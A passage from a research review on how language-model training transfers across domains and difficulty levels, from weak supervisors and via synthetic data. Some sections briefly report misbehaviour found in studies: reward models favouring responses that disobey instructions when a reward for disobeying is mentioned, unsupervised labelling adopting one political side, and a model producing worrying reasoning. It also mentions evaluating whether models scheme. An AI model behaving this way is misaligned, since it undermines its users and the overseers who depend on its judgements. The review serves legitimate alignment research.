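Results for individual models vary widely around these averages. Of two models from the same family, both trained on code, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 23.3 points outside code and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 24.3. These models also differ in their training data and methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area (mathematics, code or knowledge-based subjects). Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 1.8, and training on code also lowered scores outside code. Training on knowledge-based problems raised mathematics scores but lowered scores on knowledge-based tests.

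This last result fits what Yin and colleagues found with chat prompts. In both studies, training on broad, loosely structured material helped with mathematics much more than training on mathematics helped with that material. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains the components of structured reasoning. But their knowledge-trained model got worse in its own domain, so better reasoning about law or medicine can't explain its gain in mathematics.

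### Why the results disagree

Within the range these groups tested, model size explains little of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern at 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues saw very similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion. Hu and colleagues found that gains inside the training domain grew faster with model size than gains outside it. The leading models are much larger, and these experiments cannot show what happens at that scale.

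The starting model explains much more. Two of the studies trained models on mathematics with an answer check and then evaluated them on the same two coding tests, so their results can be compared.

| Study | Starting model | HumanEval, before → after | MBPP, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, base | 58.5 → 82.9 | 44.1 → 61.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, base | 32.9 → 87.2 | 43.1 → 65.7 |
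| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 54.9 → 56.7 | 51.4 → 56.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 70.1 → 82.0 | 64.8 → 39.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 82.9 → 78.1 | 62.8 → 53.6 |

On HumanEval, the base models gained between 12 and 54 points, while one instruct model gained about 2 and the other lost about 5. Base models have not yet learned to respond to requests in the expected way, and almost any reinforcement learning will teach them some of that. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored far below its smaller counterpart, though it is unlikely to be worse at programming. Yin and colleagues also found that it often wrote line breaks as literal symbols, and correcting these during grading raised its score on MBPP, another test of short Python programs, from 9.8 to 43.1. A good part of the apparent transfer from mathematics to code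 may therefore come from learning how to answer, and their analysis of reasoning errors does not rule this out because it covered only MATH500.

Measured transfer also depends on the test and the prompt. After the same mathematics training, the Qwen2.5 base model improved by 12 points on HumanEval and fell by 26 on MBPP. Both tests ask for short Python programs, so a real change in programming ability should have moved both scores in the same direction. Li and colleagues found an even larger effect from the prompt template. Their puzzle-trained instruct model scored 73.2 on MATH500 with the template used in its training and 1.8 with a different one.

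Differences between starting models also explain an apparent contradiction in results on Zebra puzzles. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised the base model's score on these puzzles from 0.3% to 21.5%, and training on code raised it to 31.2%. But the instruct model scored 31.5% before any reinforcement learning, and mathematics training lowered that to 29.7%. The base model's low initial score was probably due more to not answering in a usable form than to weak logic, so its gains may not show strong transfer to logic. The near-zero scores that Cheng and colleagues report for mathematics-trained models could partly have a similar cause.

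Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out models that had only been pretrained. This partly explains why they found so little transfer, because their models had already made most of the easy gains from learning to follow instructions. However, when they repeated the mathematics run with a Llama instruct model, scores outside mathematics rose by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points. Stojanovski and colleagues also started with an instruct model and found large gains, though on tasks from a single library.

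A laboratory would start from a model that already follows instructions, so the figures for such models are the most relevant to it. They show modest transfer among mathematics, code and puzzles, and little or none to professional subjects.

### Does the training only draw out what pretraining stored?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pattern across their six domains comes from differences in how much of each domain appears in pretraining text. This text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so a model already has much of the ability in these domains, and training in almost any domain can draw it out. It contains far fewer logic grids and simulation exercises, so the model has to learn something new for these and needs examples of the task itself.

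Yin and colleagues needed few prompts in their experiments, which fits this reading. About 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH500 from 71.6 to 76.4, and five times as many raised it only to 79.2, while AlpacaEval kept climbing, from 34.8 to 61.2. So little training could hardly have taught much mathematics. The gains from meaningless rewards described earlier also fit, although memorised test questions explain some of them.

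A more direct test is whether the trained model can solve anything that the base model can't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of about 92%. If training makes the model certain to solve half the problems and unable to solve the rest, it scores 50% at every k, which is far above the base model's pass@1 but far below its pass@128.

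Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, code and problems with images, across several model families. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers ruled out lucky guesses by reading the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 out of 25 problems. They concluded that the training had mostly made existing solutions easier to reach, and had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could extend that range.

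Later experiments limit this conclusion. On AIME problems, the base model again overtook Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter trained model at 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On Zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that the base models did not solve in the same number of attempts. Making the sampling more random also recovered some of the lost range, so pass@k partly reflects the sampling settings. Yin and colleagues' trained models beat their base model at every number of attempts up to 32 when they pooled three years of AIME problems. The base model might still overtake them with more attempts, and on the 2026 problems alone it had already overtaken both the mathematics-trained and chat-trained models.

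*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training would stay within the base model's range. As in the hammer puzzle, training cannot reward a correct attempt that the model never makes. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training tasks, can extend this range. If so, the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from how developers choose the tasks, and reinforcement learning may be able to go beyond it.

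The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim about pretraining. Transfer from another domain seems mostly to draw out existing ability, while reinforcement learning within a domain can sometimes add new ability, as in the Zebra puzzle result, where the models had trained on such puzzles. But the studies did not measure each domain's share of the pretraining text, so how familiar the domains are is an inference. Logic and simulation tasks are also harder for these models, and Cheng and colleagues found less transfer to hard tasks even within mathematics and code. Stojanovski and colleagues found that logic training improved performance on unusual generated graph problems, which a strict version of the claim would not predict. A better test would hold the target task fixed and vary the amount of related text in a model's pretraining data.

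### What this means for a thinly covered field

A specialty with a few hundred papers is closer to the Zebra puzzles than to mathematics in how familiar it is to a model from pretraining. If training on other domains works because of that familiarity, the laboratory should expect transfer to help with the parts of the work that are common elsewhere, such as writing code, analysing data and checking a derivation, and much less with the rest. Cheng and colleagues used 3,000 automatically checkable examples per domain to overcome this limit, which is more than such a field is likely to have.

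Familiarity with a domain is not enough for transfer. General text contains a great deal of law and medicine, but Hu and colleagues found no improvement in either from training on mathematics and code. It also contains a great deal of ordinary conversation, but training on mathematics left models far behind on chat. The source task has to exercise the ability that the target task needs, and its reward has to favour that ability. An answer check on a competition problem does not reward choosing a worthwhile question or explaining the limits of a result, even if the model could do both.

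### Whether broader training would be enough

These experiments all trained on a few domains, and some developers expect a different result from training on very many. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining. GPT-1, an early language model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do tasks that nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by a rough form of linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, developers build training tasks to produce general ability, so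 the tasks don't have to cover every skill, just as pretraining data didn't have to cover every possible sentence.

Amodei also says, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." Amodei is almost certain that there is a reliable path to AI that can do tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel, but describes a possible world in which many abilities generalise and some never fully arrive.

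In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute agree that models have become good at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. But they think direct training explains the improvement better than transfer from checkable tasks does. People can usually tell good writing from bad even when they can't state a rule for it, so developers can train on writing and similar tasks directly, using human feedback or a model's criticism of its own drafts.

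If they are right, progress in writing is weak evidence about hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is judging how much an experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming. Human feedback on such a task would reward reports that persuade reviewers, even if they contain mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Developers would have to train on an easier task instead and hope the skill transfers, without a reliable way to measure whether it did.

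Yin and colleagues' experiment bears on this dispute because some of its runs used human feedback and others did not. The models trained with an answer check improved a great deal on open-ended chat, which gives Amodei's view some support. But they remained far behind the models trained with a reward model, even with 46 times as many prompts, as expected if the reply is right. The answer-check runs that improved so much also started from a base model that won only 4.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. For a Llama instruct model, mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with a reward model raised it to 35.1.

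Neither result shows what much broader training would do. General-Reasoner used many prompts, but most were science and engineering questions with short answers. The closest test of breadth comes from Cheng and colleagues' final models, which were trained on all six domains and evaluated on two benchmarks outside the training set. At 7 billion parameters, the model scored 35.8% on following detailed instructions and 18.6% on LiveBench, a mixed benchmark. A model with narrower training did slightly better on both, at 39.6% and 19.8%. At 32 billion parameters, the six-domain model effectively tied for first on instructions, with 55.5% against 55.3% for a mathematics-trained model, and led on LiveBench by 34.3% to 28.8%. This hints that breadth helps larger models more, but LiveBench includes mathematics and coding questions, so part of that lead may come from domains the model was trained on.

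## Transfer from easy problems and weak supervision to hard problems

Training can also transfer from easy problems to hard ones within a subject. Labels tend to become less reliable as questions get harder. The laboratory's specialists can probably agree on the answers to introductory exercises, but not on whether a new result is sound. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts get about 90% of the questions right on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If training on easy questions improved a model's answers to hard ones, the specialists would only need to label the questions they can answer reliably.

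### Training on easy questions

Hase and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B, a base model, on either easy or hard questions and tested it on hard ones. The questions covered school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. The researchers defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They used very little training data, either eight to ten examples in the prompt or 160 for fine-tuning.

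They measured the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (E − U) / (H − U)

U, E and H are all accuracies on hard questions. U is the model's accuracy with no training examples, E after training on easy questions, and H after training on hard questions. If these are 50%, 58% and 60%, training on easy questions recovers 80% of the gap between U and H. The ratio doesn't show how large that gap is, since accuracies of 59%, 59.8% and 60% would also give 80%.

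In the main experiments, easy questions recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. As prompt examples, high-school questions worked as well as college questions on a test of college science and mathematics. Much easier questions helped less. Eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on the college test, and third-grade questions, for children of about eight, recovered 57%.

Easy questions can even be the better choice if they are cheaper to label or have cleaner labels. When Hase and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, training on the easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy questions also usually gave better results for the same budget if hard ones cost twice as much to label. This gives the laboratory a reason to prefer sound exercises to the same number of disputed research judgements.

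Hase and colleagues think the easy questions elicited knowledge the model already had at every level of difficulty. The easy questions did more than teach the answer format, since trivially simple questions in the same format did not work as well. However, they could not rule out that the model had memorised some test questions. They also needed correct answers to score the tests, so their results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

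### How far the difficulty can rise

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute how well easy training transfers. They defined difficulty by what language models get wrong, using published results from thousands of models on six benchmarks. They fitted a formula from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

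A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and a 12% chance if the question is two units harder.

The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the others. Models improved most on groups similar in difficulty to the training group. The gains shrank as the difference grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups, but its results dropped quickly in the harder half. Smaller models showed similar patterns.

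The two groups disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues tested whether easy questions could replace hard ones, mainly with a base model. Kordi and colleagues tested whether training on one difficulty level improved a model that already followed instructions, which probably left less to gain, as in the reinforcement-learning studies. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training at any level made almost no difference, so there was little gain for easy questions to match. Some of the training groups were also small, with about 76 questions in the smallest benchmark, and fine-tuning a whole model on so few questions may do damage unrelated to difficulty. Still, the laboratory would start from a model that follows instructions, so easy questions alone probably won't add much.

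Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people find hard are mostly not the ones models find hard. The strongest correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.56, for answer length in a mathematics benchmark, and many were near zero or negative. Questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for models. This could explain some of the transfer that Hase and colleagues found, although they got similar results with a model-based measure of difficulty. The mismatch would also help the laboratory, because specialists label questions more reliably when they find them easy, and those questions may still be hard for the model.

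Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, so *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote hard problems in simpler forms. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems then became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. Difficulty matters less when a stronger model gives feedback on each word of the attempts, a method called on-policy distillation. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that average scores differed by at most two points between training this way on only grade-school problems and on only very hard ones. A more varied set of problems generally did better than either. But on-policy distillation needs a stronger model as the teacher, and the laboratory may not have one for its specialty.

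### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The specialists could also label the hard questions and accept that many of the labels will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the fallible human. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model.

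The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor, and its accuracy is W.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student, and its accuracy is S.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy, C, is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

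Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A student that copied the supervisor exactly would score 60%, for a PGR of zero.

PGR can be high even if the weak labels contribute nothing. If the large model in the example could already score 75% from a plain prompt, without any labels, PGR would still be 50%. A measure that starts from the untrained large model, as SGR does, would be zero. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as their baseline because it often did much better than a trained weak one in their experiments. A laboratory using PGR should therefore also report the strong model's score before training.

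Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the share of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) depended on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Of these tasks, predicting preferences is the most similar to judging open-ended research, so the high figures from the language benchmarks are a poor guide to what the laboratory could expect.

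No single method improved all of these results. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess but made little difference on the language benchmarks and none on the preference task. Burns and colleagues got a large improvement on the language benchmarks by also rewarding the student for making confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. A later section describes how Anthropic has since had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods.

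A large gap in ability between supervisor and student can be a problem in other settings too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found bigger improvements when the two were closer in size. A change in the type of data can also remove the benefit. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students trained to recognise corrupted images did worse than their weak supervisors for 11 of 19 types of corruption. A student trained on specialists' labels for one kind of problem may therefore not surpass them on another.

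### Why the student copies mistakes

The training in these experiments rewards the student for matching the supervisor, including its mistakes. With unlimited data and enough training, Burns and colleagues expect the student to copy the supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. The student can do better only if it learns the intended task before it learns the mistakes, or if the mistakes are hard to learn.

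Random mistakes are hard to learn. If a supervisor mislabels 20% of examples at random, most labels for every kind of question are still right, and the simplest rule that fits them is the correct one. If it instead mislabels every question that contains a double negative, the student can learn to make the same mistake. Burns and colleagues' initial experiments with artificial errors support this, since students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

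The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, so agreement would equal the supervisor's accuracy, but actual agreement was often noticeably higher. In the preference task, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and about 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment takes correct labels, which the laboratory wouldn't have. Larger students copied fewer errors, and rewarding confidence reduced copying further.

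Theoretical work also finds a limit to weak supervision. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a suitably pretrained student first improves and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in a different framework, that plain training on weak labels does not converge on the correct answers. More labels from the same group of specialists would not remove a mistake they all make.

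Human supervisors could be harder to surpass than these experiments suggest. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave, which may make human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's. Their strong models had also seen many examples of human-level work on similar tasks during pretraining, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. A model that had to go beyond what the specialists know would have neither advantage.

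### Labels that the model generates itself

Another option is to leave out the unreliable supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned base models on labels that the models had generated. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. Each set gets the score

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

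where α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which should happen when one concept explains them all. The second rules out sets that break simple logical rules, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without it, the search can settle on giving every example the same label.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. The search keeps the new label if the score rises. It may also keep a label that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier examples and correct their labels, so bad starting labels usually do limited harm.

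The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of Llama models fine-tuned on three kinds of labels. The reference labels are correct answers, except in the helpfulness task, where they come from crowdworkers.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
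| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

People got only about 60% right on the blog posts, so the method elicited an ability beyond that of the available human judges. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison depends on how accurate its scores are.

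The coherence of labels seems to matter separately from their accuracy. Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were as accurate as the coherent ones but had random errors, and these worked less well. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same when models predicted the opinions of people in different countries. On one survey, the model's own labels gave 71.7% accuracy and correct labels gave 71.2%. But accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil.

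The method can only find concepts that the model already associates with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. The most coherent answers are those that take the fewest bits to describe using the pretrained model, so the results depend on what the model learned in pretraining. If a specialty's standard for a good result rarely appears in the pretraining text, the model's labels may consistently follow a different standard.

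In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods under less favourable conditions. Instead of ICM, they used a less compute-intensive procedure in which a model repeatedly relabels examples, guided by its previous labels. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, either without labels or on an easy labelled task.

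In one test, Canavan and colleagues measured how well methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing mostly or only safe examples. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. No method that learned from the unlabelled commands scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is impressive transfer from a very easy task, but the same approach scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

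The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics questions with political questions that have no objectively correct answer. Every method without correct labels for the task was about as confident on the political questions as on the mathematics, or more so. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that the relabelling procedure marked all politically liberal answers as correct. In a research field with unsettled questions, a model could similarly adopt one side's opinion as its grading standard and apply it confidently.

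### What decides which concept the model learns

In all these methods, more than one concept can fit the training labels. On easy questions, "this answer is true" and "most people would give this answer" may produce the same labels. They produce different labels on questions about common misconceptions, so a model that learned the second concept would get those questions wrong, however well it did on the easy ones.

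Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked for failures of this kind in *Generalization Analogies*. They trained reward models to pick the response that better follows an instruction, then tested them on different kinds of instructions, using 69 pairs of training and test sets. Many of the models seemed to generalize well. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 75% on hard visual puzzles when trained on much easier ones, and 84% on US history questions when trained on Python problems, where guessing on the history questions would give 50%.

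Other tests separated following instructions from concepts that usually go with it. When instructions mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying them, the models often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and preferred responses that repeated human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour responses typical of a character in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable person. Good transfer from Python to history was therefore not evidence that the models had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

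The researchers collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark called GENIES. The best training method they tried improved on an untrained baseline by 12 percentage points on their adjusted scale, out of a possible improvement of roughly 48. On six of the 15 pairs, it did about as well as guessing, or worse. Larger models did better on the ordinary tests, but not on those designed to separate similar concepts. These were 2023 models with at most 30 billion parameters, so current models may do better. Still, the experiment shows why good results on hard questions don't establish which concept a model has learned.

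When the labels fit several concepts, models seem to favour the one that was most prominent in what they learned from pretraining. Clymer and colleagues found that their reward models did worst where the base model assigned the right response a low probability (the reward models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the base model's). The researchers suggest that training picks up features more easily when they are common in pretraining text, though they describe their evidence as weak. The training examples could also have taught the models to use the likelihood of a response as a shortcut, but then the models should have relied on it most after training on examples where it worked well, and that relationship was weak.

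Later experiments by Canavan and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers added distracting features to mathematics problems, all unrelated to which solution was correct. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether public statements were factually correct, but almost all methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the truth. So a clear description of the task does not ensure that a model learns the intended concept.

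The specialists can sometimes separate two concepts without labeling any hard research. If they worry that the model will learn to prefer confident writing, they can write easy examples in which the confident answer is wrong and the hesitant one is right. Adding these to the training set would make confidence a poor guide to the labels. But this only works for rival concepts that someone has thought of, and easy exercises may not be able to separate some concepts, such as importance and fashionableness in research results. It is harder to check whether the model still confuses such concepts, because failures on the target task can go unnoticed when nobody has correct labels for it. A later section discusses whether testing on increasingly difficult problems can help.

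## Synthetic data in place of human-written data

The laboratory could also have a model write the examples that its specialists don't have time to write. New information then has to come from outside that model, for example from the field's papers, a stronger model, a program that checks answers, or a grader. The main methods for making synthetic data rely on different sources of this information, so some suit a field without automatic checks better than others.

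### Restating and linking a few documents

Continued pretraining on a small set of documents works poorly. According to Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, a model has to see hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, and a specialist text may state it only once. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model write the missing variety in two steps:

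1. The model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. The model then takes these entities two or three at a time, rereads the document and explains how they are related in it.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so even a short text can produce a lot of material.

Yang and colleagues started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens, probably less text than a few hundred research papers. Their method, EntiGraph, used GPT-4 Turbo to expand this to 455 million tokens, on which they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the texts, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original texts alone lowered its accuracy. Paraphrases helped less than EntiGraph's text, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026),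 which revisits the method, reports that the benefit of adding more paraphrases falls quickly.

The original Llama model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages while answering, so EntiGraph gave about 80% of the benefit of lookup. Combining EntiGraph with lookup gave 62.6%. If the laboratory only needs a model that can answer questions about what the papers contain, a search tool is simpler and works slightly better than EntiGraph alone.

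The new information in this procedure comes from the documents. Yang and colleagues say that EntiGraph rearranges knowledge and does not create it. The synthetic text therefore can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run, but it can connect facts from different documents. For example, one paper might report that a measurement is unreliable on short texts, and another that a popular method shortens texts. A model trained on both papers may learn each fact without connecting them, whereas the synthetic text can state that the method makes the measurement unreliable. In Yang and colleagues' mathematical model of the process, accuracy levels off once the synthetic text has stated everything that follows from the documents.

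GPT-4's own knowledge may explain some of the gain, but it can't explain all of it, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the texts, less than the trained Llama model. Yang and colleagues had not yet shown that a model could generate such data for itself.

EntiGraph needs no answer key, but it also has no filter for false statements. Its only safeguard against them is that the generating model has the source document in its prompt. The researchers checked some of the synthetic text by hand and found no errors, though they warn that a model might invent relations when the source is a complex research paper. The laboratory's specialists would have to check samples themselves. The test questions covered knowledge of existing texts, so the results don't show that a model trained this way could do new research.

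### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, developers train a student model to reproduce a stronger teacher model's answers to a set of prompts. The teacher supplies the new information, and developers can filter out answers that fail a check. If they have access to the teacher's probabilities for each next token, they can also train the student to match those, which carry more information than the one token the teacher chose.

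In the experiments by Wen and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o's labels worked nearly as well as reference labels on most tasks, but clearly less well for recognising common misconceptions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can also give a model abilities it lacks.

Distillation works without an automatic check if the teacher is already good at the task. But Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Absolute Zero* that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to copy. The laboratory may also lack a stronger model in its specialty. It could copy a teacher's skill at programming or statistics, but the teacher's judgements about the specialty might be no better than the student's.

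### Inventing problems that a program can check

Zhao and colleagues tried to train a model without a teacher or human-written problems. In their method, a single model invents programming puzzles and learns to solve them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For a program that sorts a list, the model might have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples.

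For the first two kinds of puzzle, each round goes as follows:

1. The model sees some earlier puzzles and proposes a different program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects the proposal if the program crashes, uses restricted packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output completes the puzzle.
3. The model attempts the puzzle, and Python checks its answers.
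4. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. It also rewards the model for proposing puzzles of useful difficulty, with a reward of 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if all or none succeed.

A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns a proposal reward of 0.75, and one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. Running the programs provides new information because the model can write a program without being able to predict its output, and running it in Python gives that output.

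This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average on six mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, and its average on three coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, though one model trained on such problems scored higher in mathematics, at 45.8%. Larger coding models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points.

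Starting from base models probably makes the gains look larger, as in the reinforcement-learning studies described earlier. The general-purpose Qwen base model improved by 10.9 points in mathematics, to about 38%, but its developers' instruct version already scored 37% without this procedure. Any standard post-training might therefore have brought out much of the same gain.

The laboratory could use the same approach where running a program can determine the correct answer, as in data analysis or simulation. It would not work for deciding which experiment is worth running, because no program could produce the correct answer. Python also checks only the answers and not the reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues found that their Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of thought while solving the puzzles.

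### Keeping the attempts that a grader prefers

When tasks have no automatic check, developers can generate many attempts at each one, have a specialist, a reward model or another language model choose the best, and fine-tune the model on those. The new information comes from these choices, and choosing one of eight attempts provides at most three bits. Still, choosing usually takes a specialist much less time than writing an example.

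*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked substantially better than training on unfiltered synthetic data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset. Reinforcement learning with a reward model, which produced the large gains in Yin and colleagues' chat experiment, works on the same principle. But that reward model depended on many human preferences, which a young specialty would not have.

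A grader can only remove the mistakes it detects, and more rounds of filtering and training with the same grader will not remove the rest. Suppose that of every 100 attempts, 20 are right, 72 contain mistakes the grader detects and 8 contain mistakes it always misses. The grader keeps 28 attempts, of which 71% are right. If the next model is trained on these and reproduces their proportions, its accuracy rises from 20% to 71%, but the share of its work with undetected mistakes also rises from 8% to 29%.

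*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes this as moving the problem to the verifier, since repeated filtering makes the training data converge on the verifier's preferences. It derives a limit on the damage:

true reward in the long run ≥ reward according to the verifier − C · √(2ε)

where C is the largest possible reward and ε measures how far the verifier's judgements diverge from the truth. With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the true reward could be up to 0.2 lower than the verifier's score. The laboratory can estimate ε only from cases with known answers, so it would still need some reliable judgements from specialists.

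### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Training each model on data generated by the previous one can also cause model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Successive models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output may become much less varied and bear little resemblance to the original data.

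This can happen even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally common ideas and each document discusses one of them. A model writes 1,000 documents, choosing an idea at random for each, and the next model trains only on those documents. Each idea has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and no later model can recover a missing idea. The chance that an idea has been lost rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. About 160 ideas are then left, each appearing on average about six times as often as at the start.

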